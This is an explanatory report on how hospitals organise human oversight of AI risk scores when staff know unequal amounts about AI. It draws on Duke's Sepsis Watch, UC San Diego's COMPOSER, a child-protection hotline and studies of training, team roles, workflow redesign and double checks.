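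The players also did poorly on those questions. Their first answers, given before they had seen anything from the AI, were correct for 42.8% of all questions, but the published totals imply that they were correct for only about 16% of the questions on which both AIs failed. Similarly, a nurse who examines the patient without looking at the score may be least reliable on the patients whom the score gets wrong, for instance because their symptoms are unusual.

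However, it doesn't follow that AI assistance creates more shared mistakes. Imagine two quiz teams that are each wrong 57.2% of the time without AI. Even if their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 0.572² = 33% of questions. With AI, the teams were wrong 18.3% of the time. If two assisted teams made exactly the same mistakes, they would both be wrong on 18.3% of questions, which is still far fewer than 33%. In general, assistance can't increase the number of shared mistakes as long as

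assisted error rate < (unassisted error rate)²

This condition is easy to satisfy for quiz players, because the questions were hard and the AIs were much better at them. It is much stricter for skilled staff. If two clinicians are each wrong 10% of the time, independently, both are wrong in 1% of cases. If AI assistance made their errors overlap completely, it would have to bring each clinician's error rate below 1% to reduce shared mistakes. Errors rarely overlap completely in practice, so assistance may well reduce shared mistakes without meeting this condition, but the reduction is then not guaranteed.

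An overseer also cares whether she can find the mistakes that remain, which a count of mistakes does not measure. In the invented comparison, a second unassisted team would correctly answer 43% of the questions that the first got wrong, so asking it could expose many errors, but a second assisted team that made exactly the same mistakes as the first would expose none. A hospital could therefore reduce the number of errors while making second opinions useless for finding the rest. The specialist would do better to ask someone who has not seen the score, or to look for a different kind of evidence, such as a blood test.

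### The experiment that would answer the question

| Study | Who worked together | What differed between conditions or teams | What colleagues knew about AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narayanan and Feigh | One human manager and two AI agents | What the manager knew about the agents, and whether they contradicted each other | There were no human colleagues |
| Zvelebilova and colleagues | Three or four people and a voice assistant | Whether the AI's information was helpful or misleading, and how its voice sounded | Not varied |
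| Gor and colleagues | Up to three quiz players and two AI agents | Nothing by design, but teams differed in skill and in the agents they chose | Not varied |

The first two studies vary information, and the third compares the same players before and after they saw the AI's answers. None gives AI to some groups but not others, and none varies AI literacy. These experiments therefore don't test whether less knowledgeable colleagues make a competent overseer less effective.

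A direct test could borrow from all three. Researchers would train every overseer on one system and check that each had reached the same standard. They would then randomly assign each overseer to colleagues who had learned how the system fails or to equally skilled colleagues who had not. Some of the outputs would be wrong, and some clues to the errors would be visible only to a colleague, as in a hidden-profile task. The researchers would measure the reporting, detection and carry-through rates separately.

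It would take more teams than any of these studies had, unless the effect were very large. Say that untrained colleagues report 50% of the errors and trained ones 65%. For a usual standard of proof (an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm), a study with independent observations needs about

7.84 × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.65 × 0.35) ÷ 0.15² ≈ 166 errors in each condition.

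Errors within one team aren't independent, because a team that reports one is likely to report the next. With ten errors per team and a moderate correlation of 0.2 between them, the number of errors needed rises by a factor of 2.8, to about 466 errors or 47 teams in each condition. If training raised reporting from 50% to 90%, the same calculation gives only about five teams per condition, although the formula is unreliable with so few. A study the size of the quiz tournament could therefore detect a large effect of colleagues' AI literacy, but could easily miss a moderate one that would still matter to patients.

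## What has happened where a trained group watched the AI and others had to act on it?

In November 2018, a small team of nurses at Duke University Hospital in North Carolina began watching an AI sepsis model and phoning emergency physicians about the patients it flagged. The physicians knew little about the model, and some were suspicious of the calls. Cooperation improved over time, mostly because the nurses learned how to approach the physicians. Teaching the physicians about AI contributed very little.

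This is the closest real case here to the nurse specialist's position, but it isn't a direct test. The researchers didn't measure the physicians' AI literacy or compare them with better-informed colleagues.

### Sepsis Watch at Duke

In sepsis, the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Early treatment saves lives, but the early signs are easy to miss. The US agency that runs Medicare rates hospitals on whether they complete a "bundle" of tests and treatments, including blood cultures, a lactate test and antibiotics, by three-hour and six-hour deadlines. *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* (Sendak, Ratliff and colleagues, 2020) reports that of 1,377 adults who developed sepsis in Duke's emergency department between March and August 2018, only 51% got all three of those items within three hours, and 122 died in hospital.

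Duke's model, Sepsis Watch, estimates every hour how likely each emergency patient is to develop sepsis within four hours. Every five minutes, a separate program checks who already meets the criteria. Patients appear on a tablet as coloured cards: black if they meet the criteria, red for high risk, orange for medium and yellow for low. A nurse from the hospital's rapid response team reads the records of patients with black or red cards and phones the attending physician, the senior doctor in charge of them. If the physician agrees that sepsis is likely, the nurse checks that the emergency staff complete the bundle. She doesn't treat these patients, and she can't move anyone to the treatment list until the physician confirms the need for treatment.

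The hospital's earlier warning systems had caused alarm fatigue among frontline staff without improving patient outcomes, so the project team wanted someone to sort the alerts first. The hospital chose rapid response nurses because they knew critical care and already went to deteriorating patients all over the hospital. Research had also linked teams like theirs to better sepsis treatment.

But the nurses belonged to cardiology, which wasn't primarily responsible for the quality of sepsis care, according to *The algorithm journey map* (Boag, Hasan and colleagues, 2024). Their managers would have had little reason to give them time for it. So the hospital moved them into a new patient response programme that did have this responsibility, and the physician who had championed Sepsis Watch became its director. Before the nurses had made any calls, the move had dealt with one way managers can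 keep an overseer from doing her job.

The project team still overlooked an important group of managers, the nurse leaders who controlled resources for the launch. It had cleared its plans with senior physicians and assumed that the nursing side would hear about them, but the two professions had separate chains of command. The nurse leaders joined only at a late stage, which Boag and colleagues describe as stressful. Their account comes from six members of the innovation team behind Sepsis Watch, and the nurse leaders might give a more critical one.

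### What the physicians knew

The nurses got far more training than the physicians. They reviewed the diagnosis and treatment of sepsis in person, walked through the workflow and practised on a test version with made-up patients. The physicians heard about the programme in faculty meetings and by email. Both groups saw figures on the model's performance and examples of patients whose sepsis it could have detected hours before they were diagnosed.

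For *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows*, Sandhu, Lin and colleagues (2020) interviewed seven of the physicians and eight of the nurses between January and April 2019. One nurse recalled that the early calls were very difficult. Physicians asked who she was and whether this was some kind of lawsuit. They worried that a patient they had decided not to treat might develop sepsis and sue them.

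Physicians also misunderstood the score. Another nurse described colleagues who saw no reason to treat patients with stable vital signs, although the model was meant to catch patients before their vital signs changed. Others asked why a patient who didn't look septic was at high risk, and the nurses couldn't tell them because the model's output doesn't include reasons. Dina Sarro, a nurse practitioner who worked on the project, describes the same problem in the WIRED article *AI Can Help Patients—but Only If Doctors Understand It*: "I wouldn't have a good answer because it's based on an algorithm."

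Duke's clinical leaders had accepted this when they put accuracy ahead of interpretability. Their reasoning was sensible, since sepsis has many causes and the treatment is largely the same for all of them, but the nurses had to answer the questions.

The nurses didn't understand the model very well either. Both groups told Sandhu and colleagues that they lacked the knowledge to judge its validity. So the gap between them was probably less in their knowledge of AI in general than in their knowledge of this programme. The nurses knew that the score was a forecast, what the colours meant and what should happen after a call. A physician could have learned that in ten minutes, and it might have prevented much of the early trouble. This is some support for teaching colleagues a few facts about one system rather than giving them a general course on AI.

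Duke's project team described Sepsis Watch as a tool to support physicians and nurses, and never used the term "artificial intelligence" in any presentation or message. Sendak and colleagues explain that they had to be careful about physicians' authority over their own patients. This wording may well have helped, but it may also have made physicians less likely to consider how such a model can go wrong.

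### How the nurses won cooperation

Before Sepsis Watch, the rapid response nurses had barely dealt with the emergency physicians. One nurse said of the physicians, "They don't know who we are, they don't really know what we do." In terms of transactive memory, a group's shared knowledge of who knows what, the physicians did not know what expertise these nurses had.

In the four weeks before the launch, the project team spent nearly a dozen hours a week building relationships and setting up ways to communicate. Leaders from both sides met weekly. Physicians and nurses who had helped design the system recommended it to their peers, while the lead statisticians and developers mostly kept away from the frontline staff. On launch day, the department's medical director told the physicians to expect calls from noon.

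After that, the nurses worked out their own way of phoning physicians. They grouped patients from the same part of the department into one call, avoided phoning just before a shift change, and asked whether it was a good time. Some also mentioned something from the patient's record to show that they had done more than read a colour off a screen. One nurse would bring up the patient's cough and the test and antibiotics he had already had, then ask whether the physician was thinking of sepsis. *Disruption and Repair*, Data & Society's page for a talk with Sarro and a programme manager, adds that the nurses used what they knew of the team's schedules.

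Elish and Watkins, in *Repairing Innovation*, call all this "repair work". A new system disrupts habits and relationships that people rely on, and somebody has to repair them before the system is useful. At Duke, nurses did most of this work, and Elish and Watkins argue that such work often goes unseen and undervalued. According to Royer's summary of their report, also titled *Repairing Innovation* (2020), the arrangement was difficult partly because it reversed the usual hierarchy, with nurses phoning senior physicians about a possible diagnosis in patients the nurses had never seen.

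Physicians preferred a call to a pop-up. They admitted they were more likely to ignore automated alerts, whereas a person on the phone got their attention at once. But one described every call as "completely disruptive to workflow", and even less helpful when it contained nothing new. Duke later stopped requiring calls if the physician had clearly ruled out sepsis or already started treatment.

The project team also shortened the chain of people between the rapid response nurse and the patient. At first, the rapid response nurse phoned a charge nurse, who managed patient intake and then had to tell the bedside nurse. The team found that the message needed to go straight to whoever was caring for the patient, so it had the rapid response nurse call the bedside nurse directly. One physician similarly complained that attending physicians who were called then had to track down the junior doctor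 and the nurse. An overseer's message can get lost at any of these handovers, even if everyone agrees with it.

One nurse said that if a physician wasn't worried about sepsis, she didn't argue, because physicians are "the ones that know the patient". She was probably right in most cases, since she was looking at a screen and they weren't. But it meant that the physician decided how much influence she had over treatment, however tactful she was. Sandhu and colleagues don't report how often a nurse's call changed what a physician did.

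Sendak and colleagues estimate that the whole project took about 8,000 hours of staff time, roughly four people working full-time for a year, not counting students and trainee doctors. Much of that presumably went into building the model and the software. At the rate they give, the relationship-building in the last four weeks comes to fewer than 50 hours. The estimate doesn't seem to include the nurses' effort on the calls every shift, which supports Elish and Watkins's point.

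### What good relations could not fix

One physician noticed that whenever they ordered blood cultures, a call from Sepsis Watch came an hour later. The two were probably connected. To make the model's predictions more accurate, the developers had given it information about what clinicians do when they suspect sepsis, such as measuring lactate or giving antibiotics. A call could therefore partly reflect the physician's own suspicion. Anyone who didn't know that would naturally mistake the call for a second opinion, the same kind of false confirmation a specialist gets from trusting an anchored nurse. This physician had worked it out from experience, without a course on AI.

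Missed patients were a harder problem. A physician recalled at least two who had gone to intensive care without any call from Sepsis Watch. The nurse with the tablet had little chance of noticing such errors if the patients' cards looked reassuring. The emergency staff could see them, but would have had to tell somebody. Staff could give feedback at meetings, by email or through a short survey on the tablet, which the nurses had. The physicians interviewed mainly asked to hear about patients whom Sepsis Watch had caught and they had missed. Hearing about those patients would help the physicians trust the model, but it wouldn't help the nurses find its errors.

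Silence also hid that some people weren't using the system. Duke had given tablets to the nurses who coordinate patient flow in the emergency department, but the innovation team learned only after a few months that the nurses were too busy to look at them.

The rapid response nurses held back too. They were uncomfortable assessing a high-risk patient when the record contained little information, and often waited for more results before they felt confident enough to call the physician. But the model already predicted well in the patient's first hour, so waiting lost some of the early warning time. Sandhu and colleagues propose better training or a different workflow. The nurses may also have hesitated because the physician might be sceptical.

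The interviews have obvious weaknesses, since all 15 people volunteered and four of them, three nurses and a physician, had helped to develop Sepsis Watch. The calls also differ from an override, because a Duke nurse usually had to persuade a doubtful physician to take the model seriously, whereas a specialist who has found a wrong score needs the physician to disregard it. A physician's distrust of the model will therefore make the nurse's job harder but the specialist's easier.

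### Sepsis Watch since the pilot

In June 2019, Duke extended Sepsis Watch to the emergency departments of its two community hospitals. Extending it to the general wards was harder because the developers had left out data from intensive care, so they had to start a "2.0" project. Duke Institute for Health Innovation's *Intrapreneurs 2025* (2025) lists an expansion of version 2.0 into one of the community hospitals. *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation* (Valan, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) tested the model on data from another health system's emergency departments. The results help in judging the model's predictions, but they don't show whether nurses elsewhere could get physicians to listen.

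There is little evidence on patients. The Duke Institute for Health Innovation, which built the system, says that compliance with the three-hour bundle has doubled since the launch. This can't refer to the 51% in Sendak and colleagues' paper, because doubling that would exceed 100%. The institute must be using a different measure or a different group of patients. *Exploring the Potentials of Artificial Intelligence in Sepsis Management*, a review, mistakenly presents some of Duke's figures from before the launch as an improvement.

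If compliance did double, the model may not be the only cause. Elish and Watkins wonder whether the calls helped by reminding physicians about sepsis. A nurse who phones about sepsis many times a day and then follows up on the antibiotics might well improve compliance even with a much cruder list of patients.

### Alerts to the nurse at the bedside

UC San Diego Health in California also put nurses between a sepsis model and the physicians, but it used the nurses already looking after the patients. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) reports what happened in the health system's two emergency departments after the model, COMPOSER, went live in December 2022. The team chose nurses because they open patients' records often. An emergency physician may have 15 to 20 patients and might not open the right record in time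 to see an alert.

When a nurse opens the record of a patient at risk, the alert appears with the main factors behind the model's prediction. She can answer that she suspects no infection, that treatment or tests are under way, or that she will notify the physician immediately. If she picks the last option, she can message the physician from the same screen.

| | Duke | UC San Diego |
|---|---|---|
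| Who sees the alert first | A rapid response nurse with a tablet | An emergency nurse who opens the patient's record |
| Contact with the patient | None, she works from the record | Usually direct |
| Volume | About 21 patients a day with black or red cards | 235 alerts a month, or 1.65 per nurse |
| Reasons for the score | None | The model's main reasons |
| Contact with the physician | Telephone | Secure message available |

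The San Diego nurse can look at the patient and tell a physician why the alert appeared. But she gets little practice. A Duke nurse would see about ten flagged patients in a 12-hour shift, while a San Diego nurse needs around six months to see that many alerts. The quiz players who learned which AIs to trust learned by watching them succeed and fail repeatedly.

COMPOSER also has some protection against bad inputs. If a patient's data differ too much from the cases it learned from, perhaps because of a typing error, it labels the case "indeterminate" and gives no prediction. This should catch a pulse of 800, but probably not a normal breathing rate that a nurse made up.

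Nurses chose "will notify" for about 55% of the alerts and closed about 6% without answering. The 55% records only what nurses said they would do. Boussina and colleagues don't report how many messages physicians received or what the physicians thought of them. Some of the other patients were already getting treatment, so the 55% also doesn't measure how often nurses followed the alerts.

In earlier tests at the same setting, only about one alert in five was correct. If that held in San Diego's emergency departments, then of every 100 alerts, 20 were correct and nurses meant to pass on 55, so at least 35 of those 55 were false alarms. The nurses may have been right to pass on so many, since a message takes little effort and untreated sepsis can kill. But a physician who knows nothing about the model and gets mostly false alarms may start to ignore the messages, and would usually be right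 to. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, which covers a model used at hundreds of US hospitals, found that it too produced a great many alerts, with a low share of them correct.

### Did the San Diego arrangement save lives?

Boussina and colleagues compared 5,065 patients with sepsis from before COMPOSER's launch with 1,152 from the five months after it. Deaths in hospital fell from 10.3% to 9.5%. They report a larger reduction, of 1.9 percentage points, because their statistical model predicted that 11.4% would have died without COMPOSER. More than half of the estimated benefit is therefore a predicted rise in deaths that didn't happen. Such a rise is plausible, since more patients with sepsis tend to die in winter, but nobody can observe what would have happened without COMPOSER. The reduction was statistically significant at only one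 of the two hospitals. Bundle compliance rose from 48.3% to 53.4%, and almost none of the estimated improvement depends on the model's prediction.

Patients with sepsis also got antibiotics sooner when the nurse had chosen to notify the physician. In the paper's example, an 80-year-old man would wait 7.7 hours, compared with 14.5 if the nurse had suspected no infection. But nurses presumably chose "no infection suspected" for patients who didn't look infected, and physicians would have been slower to treat those patients anyway. When nurses answered that treatment was already under way, the alert could add little to the patients' care, yet those patients got antibiotics nearly as early as the ones whose nurses said they would notify somebody. So notifying the physician may have sped up treatment, but much of the difference probably comes from differences between the patients.

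Boussina and colleagues explain the results by pointing to the many alerts that nurses meant to pass on. They also cite work in other clinical areas where AI gave nurses and physicians a "shared mental model", or common understanding, of which patients were in danger. They didn't measure whether this happened in San Diego, but it might have, since nurses could pass on the reasons for a warning along with the warning itself. But if a nurse and a physician both base their view on the same alert, they can both be misled when it is wrong.

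None of this can isolate the effect of AI literacy, because the hospitals introduced the model, the alerts, the message button, the nurses' education and regular feedback together, in both departments at the same time. Staff may also have paid more attention to sepsis. Kim, Ko and colleagues (2024), in *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments*, pooled 22 studies and found lower mortality with sepsis alert systems in general, including manual notifications. A hospital could therefore see fewer deaths after introducing alerts even if nobody there understood AI any better.

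### Wrong scores at a child-protection hotline

Staff at the child-protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, could doubt wrong risk scores without a specialist overseer at their side. They decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate, with the help of a score that software calculates from county records. For a time, a technical fault made some of the scores wrong. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) used the fault to study whether staff followed wrong scores as readily as correct ones.

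Staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score on the screen was wrong, even where they needed a supervisor's approval to depart from it. This was probably because they also knew what the caller had reported, so they could notice when a score didn't fit. The Duke nurse is less well placed to do this because she has only the patient's record, much of which the model also uses.

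The study used records of decisions and didn't test what the staff knew about the model, so it can't show that AI literacy is unnecessary. Staff were less likely to follow wrong scores, but they still followed plenty of them. A screener's doubt about one of the highest scores could change the outcome only if a supervisor agreed. Someone who departs from a wrong score has dealt with one family's case but hasn't reported a fault. Unless the county counts such decisions or asks about them, the people who maintain the software may not find out that anything is wrong.

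## How can work be organised so that oversight survives uneven AI knowledge?

An organisation can teach everyone more about AI, spread oversight across a team, or redesign the work so that colleagues need to know less. For the invented hospital, redesign is the best place to start, because it also works for an agency nurse on her first night. A short briefing and a few clearly assigned roles can then cover what software can't. This ranking is a judgement from indirect evidence, since none of the research below compares the three strategies.

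### Teach everyone about AI

The case for teaching everyone about AI is strongest where nobody can predict what will go wrong. A nurse who understands how prediction models fail might notice a fault that no instruction card mentions, and she can apply that knowledge to the next AI tool she uses.

A finance clerk and a nurse specialist don't need the same course. Interface's *An operational framework for AI literacy in the workplace* (2026) divides staff into three tiers by how much they deal with AI and how serious the consequences are, regardless of seniority or technical background. Staff in each tier also learn what the tiers below are taught.

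| Tier | Who belongs to it | What they should learn | What the organisation records |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0, awareness | Everyone who works for the organisation, including contractors | What AI is, which systems the organisation uses, common risks such as made-up outputs and bias, and whom to tell about a problem | That awareness training or something similar took place |
| L1, system knowledge | People whose job requires them to use an AI system | What the system can and can't do, how it fails, how to check its outputs, when to escalate | Training on that system, with written reasons that link it to roles and risks |
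| L2, deep competence | People who operate or oversee a high-risk AI system | How to monitor the system, recognise malfunctions, bias and a gradual loss of accuracy, and when and how to override it | A competence assessment, reviewed at least once a year or when the system changes |

The most useful feature for an overseer is that even L0 covers escalation, so a care assistant would learn whom to tell about an odd score. The framework fits the rest of the ward less well. The pharmacist doesn't use the score, so she belongs in L0, where she would learn that AI can make things up but not that this score relies on the pulse, the one fact the specialist needs her to know. Interface puts anyone who uses a high-risk tool in L2. If the score counts as high-risk, every ward nurse would need deep competence and a yearly assessment. For 240 nurses at half a day each, that comes to 960 hours.

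A hospital could fix this by also asking, for each role, what that person might notice that the overseer can't see. The pharmacist would then learn a few facts about the score, and the ward nurses would learn less than L2 requires.

Training content for the lowest tier can be free. Interface points to Elements of AI, a Finnish online course with more than two million enrolments. The main expense is staff time, which recurs whenever people leave or a manufacturer changes its software.

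The main objection is that nobody knows how much a general course improves oversight. In the Romanian hospital, nurses who had attended a course on AI rules were not clearly better at following the procedure once the researchers had made the groups more alike. Interface advises against certificates in AI literacy for now, because they could encourage box-ticking and untested courses, and wants validated ways to measure literacy first. It also notes that company training often concentrates on productivity. Such training doesn't necessarily teach a nurse to doubt an AI tool.

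### Spread oversight across the team

Morgan, Hashem and colleagues (2023) point out in *'Team-in-the-loop'* that teams usually do the overseeing in hospitals. For instance, a consultant questions a junior doctor's plan, or staff from several professions meet to decide on a treatment. People often describe oversight as a "human in the loop", but that phrase suggests one person watching one machine.

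To describe how such teams work, they borrow from the political economist Elinor Ostrom, who studied how people organise repeated dealings with each other. Her "rules in use" are the dos and don'ts that people learn on the job, whether or not anyone has written them down. Ostrom distinguished seven types. Morgan and colleagues apply them to health care in England and Wales, and four of them are especially relevant to the ward:

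- Position rules determine what each role may do. Morgan and colleagues cite a 2022 report which found that the National Health Service often paid its digital specialists on administrative grades and seldom gave them a say in senior decisions. An analyst who sees a score getting worse may therefore have nobody senior to tell.
- Boundary rules determine who may enter or leave a role. If AI takes over the tasks on which junior doctors learn, fewer of them may later have the skills to oversee it.
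- Aggregation rules determine how several opinions become one decision. A named consultant is responsible for each patient, and colleagues' opinions don't all carry the same weight.
- Information rules determine who tells whom what. Junior staff sometimes keep relevant facts from their seniors, and a consultant who cross-examines them can make this worse.

A hospital could go through these rules before it introduces the score. Its policy may allow anyone to question an output, while the rule in use is that nobody rings a consultant at night about a number. A frank conversation with the night staff might reveal that, though training in AI wouldn't. Morgan and colleagues' approach can help a hospital look for weak points, but they worked mainly from existing literature, call for empirical research, and don't show that the approach makes patients safer.

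Gaube and colleagues also divide oversight by time and scale. Real-time oversight deals with single outputs before they do harm, as when the specialist marks the score for bed 12 as unreliable. Systemic oversight covers many cases and can lead to retraining or redesign. Compliance oversight enforces laws and contracts. On the ward, an IT analyst would handle systemic oversight by comparing scores with what later happened to patients, which could reveal a slow decline in accuracy after a software update.

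The divisions only help if information passes between them. In Gaube and colleagues' radiology example, a radiologist overrides one wrong output, a committee limits the AI to certain patient groups, and a clinical lead suspends it for the affected uses and informs the supplier. Gaube and colleagues also provide a template for organisations to record what people monitor at each layer, how often, who decides and what they can do about a problem.

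The Dagstuhl seminar worked through a similar division for self-driving cars. Langer and colleagues describe one person who oversees a fleet remotely, with the cars passing critical situations to her. Because she has to switch from whatever she was doing, she needs to know at once which car it is, where it is, why it needs help and what she could do. Passengers can intervene only by contacting her. The nurse specialist is in much the same position when a ward calls, and would benefit from the same kind of information in a fixed order.

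A team can have more chances to notice an error because its members see different things. One talk at Dagstuhl described how ordinary users of online platforms had found harms that formal audits missed. But teamwork also takes coordination, as Duke's nurses found when they had to win over physicians for Sepsis Watch.

The main objection is that shared responsibility can leave nobody responsible. *The AI Colleague* (Yuh, Cho and Lee, 2026) argues that better knowledge wouldn't remove this problem. One of its examples is software that drafts a clinical note from a recorded conversation. Everyone on a team may know that such drafts contain occasional errors, but that doesn't settle who checks the draft, who signs it, or what the team does when someone later finds an invented detail. Another example is an imagined disagreement between a nurse who reports a worrying AI score and a junior doctor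 who believes the patient is stable. Even if both understand the score, they still need a way to decide.

Yuh and colleagues, who are medical educators, argue for a new kind of team education but offer no data. Their argument is sound even so, because a person can know everything about a system's errors and still not know whose job it is to look for them. This is equally a reason not to spread oversight across a team without saying who does what.

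Half a page of rules would settle most of this for the invented ward. A nurse who doubts a score calls the specialist, who decides whether to mark it as unreliable. If she marks it, the physician examines the patient within 30 minutes and signs the treatment decision. If the specialist and the physician disagree about the patient, the consultant on call decides.

*Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* (Salgado-Criado, 2025) offers a rule of thumb for when to use a group. The ten executives interviewed in Spain often preferred groups for monitoring a system's overall behaviour and individuals for examining particular decisions. Most of them used AI for jobs such as setting hotel prices, and only those in banking were responsible for high-risk systems. Still, the division makes sense for the ward, where decisions about a patient can't wait for a committee, but there is time for a group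 to review a decline in accuracy over several months.

### Redesign the work so that colleagues need to know less

The third strategy changes the software and the routines around it, so that the right thing happens even if a colleague has forgotten the training or never had any.

| Measure | Failure it addresses | What colleagues still need to know |
|---|---|---|
| Let the overseer see inputs as well as outputs | She sees only the score, and nobody tells her how the readings came about | Nothing |
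| Label AI-derived information in handovers | Readers mistake a copied alert for a physician's opinion | What the label means |
| Set simple triggers for escalation | Staff see an odd score and don't report it | When to call, and whom |
| Protect the authority to stop the system | Colleagues ignore or undo an override, or managers discourage it | That an override counts until the overseer lifts it |
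| Have the overseer check a random sample | Nobody notices the error | Nothing |
| Name a deputy | The overseer is off duty or has left | Who is on duty |

The specialist can spot false data more easily if she has access to the AI's inputs. A single made-up breathing rate looks normal, but if she lists all the readings from a ward and finds that 23 of 25 patients had a rate of exactly 16 this morning, she knows that somebody has been guessing.

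She would have little time for this if she had to approve every score. Salgado-Criado argues that a person who takes part in each decision is part of the process and can't also oversee it. In his view, an overseer observes the whole process from outside and can change it or take it out of use. Gaube and colleagues are less strict and allow one person to do both jobs, but his argument is a good reason not to fill the specialist's day with approvals.

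Labels let readers know where a sentence came from. Yuh and colleagues explain that people who know that something came from an AI system can judge how it is likely to be wrong, how carefully to check it and how much weight to give it. On the ward, the software itself could insert the alert into the notes, with a label that stays attached when someone copies the text. If a chatbot drafts the whole handover, though, readers will soon stop noticing labels on every line, so the hospital might label only the statements that nobody has checked.

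Nurses should be able to apply an escalation trigger by recognising a situation, without having to judge an AI system. For example, a nurse who calls a physician about a patient whose score is below 30 could be required to tell the specialist too. Better still, the software could notify the specialist whenever somebody calls the rapid response team to a patient with a low score. The specialist would then hear about the grey, sweating man with a score of 12 even if his nurse had never thought about the score. As in the Dagstuhl example, the message could give the bed, the score, what doesn't fit and what the nurse has already done.

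Some people might even enjoy reporting. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* describes workshops in which 12 people with grading experience oversaw an AI that graded student tests, then designed a better screen for the job. One group added a "Board of Shame" for sharing odd answers with other tutors, and one participant said they would bookmark every weird case. A ward could keep a similar collection of strange scores, with a kinder title and without patients' names.

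An overseer's authority needs protection because people at work tend to serve their employer's interests. Much of the advice on this comes from the EDPS's *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), which cites field experiments with 1,400 professionals in recruitment and lending. They were no more inclined to follow an AI's recommendations when these were fair than when they were unfair, and they tended to put the company's interests above fairness even when nobody had spelled those interests out. An overseer who knows that her director is proud of the new score may hesitate to challenge it for the same reason.

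The hospital could make her authority depend on how much is at stake. She might mark a single score as unreliable with one click, suspend the score on one ward without asking anybody, and need a clinical lead's agreement only to switch it off everywhere. Suspending the score carries a risk, since it may be preventing cardiac arrests. An override should replace the number on the physician's screen with a request to examine the patient. That way, a physician who never reads her notes will still see the override, and an IT technician won't mistake it for a fault.

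After an accident, the EDPS recommends asking what in the system and procedures allowed it, not why the overseer failed to stop it. Managers should treat a needless suspension the same way, or the specialist will learn to do nothing when in doubt.

Sampling can catch errors that nobody reports, but the EDPS points out two serious limits. Reviewers often look at decisions that have already taken effect, and people outside the sample get no protection. Delay is less of a problem on the ward, because the score is a forecast and a check on the same day may still be in time. To reduce the second limit, the EDPS suggests sampling more heavily where the risk is high or the system's confidence is low.

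Targeted checks can save a lot of time. Suppose that 20 of the hospital's 200 patients take a drug that slows the pulse, and that half of all unreported errors concern them. Checking those 20 takes 100 minutes at five minutes each. If colleagues report half of all errors, these checks raise the share that reaches the specialist from 50% to 75%. Checking a random 30% of patients takes five hours and raises the share only to 65%. But the specialist can target only the weaknesses she already knows about. A few random checks help her discover others, so the hospital needs both.

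The grading workshops suggest that an overseer may not stick to a sample. Participants had 20 minutes for 82 answers, less than 15 seconds each, but most still began by regrading everything themselves, which they found inefficient and frustrating. One said the layout had made them fall back into old habits. When they designed their own screens, all four groups added ways to pick out the answers most worth checking, and two deliberately left out a button for accepting each one. Twelve people grading tests are limited evidence about hospitals, but it would be sensible to show the specialist today's sample rather than a list of 200 patients.

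A specialist who works 40 hours a week is there for 24% of the 168 hours in which patients may need her, and a deputy raises this to 48% at most. A deputy can therefore cover holidays and resignations, but somebody else has to take the calls at night. The rapid response nurses are an obvious choice. They could have the authority to mark one score as unreliable and leave larger decisions until morning.

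Salgado-Criado warns that new overseers are a risk where turnover is high, and reports that overseers and operators can swap roles to understand each other's work. If the deputy sometimes works as an ordinary ward nurse, she will also hear about unreported problems.

The main objection to redesign is that it guards only against failures somebody foresaw. If the software handles everything, colleagues may stop thinking about the score, and then nobody notices a fault the designers missed. The hospital also depends on the manufacturer for many of the changes.

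Adding one safeguard after another to a bad product is also dangerous. The EDPS warns organisations not to use human oversight as an excuse for a defective system. If drugs that slow the pulse regularly distort the score, the manufacturer should include them in the calculation. Until it does, the hospital could stop using the score for patients who take them. Either would be better than relying on a pharmacist to remember to call.

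### Do double checks and communication training work?

A second check seems an easy way to make up for one person's ignorance. The EDPS describes two forms of this "four-eyes principle". In the sequential form, one person decides and another reviews the decision. In the parallel form, each judges the case without knowing the other's view, much as EU law requires for matches from remote biometric identification.

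Hospitals have long used double checks for medicines, with disappointing results. In *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2021), Westbrook, Li and colleagues observed 298 nurses giving 5,140 doses in an Australian children's hospital. Hospital policy required a double check for 3,563 of the doses, but the second nurse checked independently in only 1% of those cases. In 92.5%, the first nurse shared information that could influence the second.

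Where the policy required a check, double-checked doses were not clearly safer than doses that had not been double-checked. The odds of an error were 11% lower, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 21% higher. When nurses double-checked voluntarily, the odds were 29% lower. This may be because they paid more attention when the check was their own idea, or because careful nurses check more often. Each check took 6.4 minutes on average.

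The lesson about independence probably applies on the ward too, since a nurse who has already seen the score is in the same position as one who has just heard her colleague's answer. The size of the effect will probably differ, because a nurse who checks a dose can compare it with a prescription, whereas no document states a patient's true risk. Time is also a problem, since double-checking 200 patients once a day at 6.4 minutes each would take more than 21 hours.

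The specialist should therefore save second checks for scores she already doubts, and ask the nurse how the patient looks before mentioning the score. If the nurse has already seen the score, the specialist can ask for a new fact, such as a recount of the patient's breaths, instead of an opinion.

Communication training has a better record. Many programmes borrow from airlines, which teach crews to brief each other and challenge the captain. In *Association Between Implementation of a Medical Team Training Program and Surgical Mortality* (2010), Neily, Mills and colleagues studied such a programme in 108 US veterans' hospitals. Surgical deaths fell by 18% in the 74 hospitals that had received the training and by 7% in the 34 that hadn't yet.

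This doesn't prove that the programme saved that many lives. The trained hospitals had more room to improve, because they started with 17 deaths per 1,000 operations and the others with 15. Both groups ended at 14. The programme also required months of preparation, a full day of training for surgical teams and a year of follow-up coaching.

*Changes in Medical Errors after Implementation of a Handoff Program* (2014), by Starmer, Spector and colleagues, is closer to the ward's problem. Nine hospitals taught junior paediatric doctors a standard way of handing over patients, aloud and in writing. Across 10,740 admissions, medical errors fell from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions, and preventable harmful events from 4.7 to 3.3. Handovers took hardly any longer. The study compared the same hospitals before and after the change, so other improvements may have contributed.

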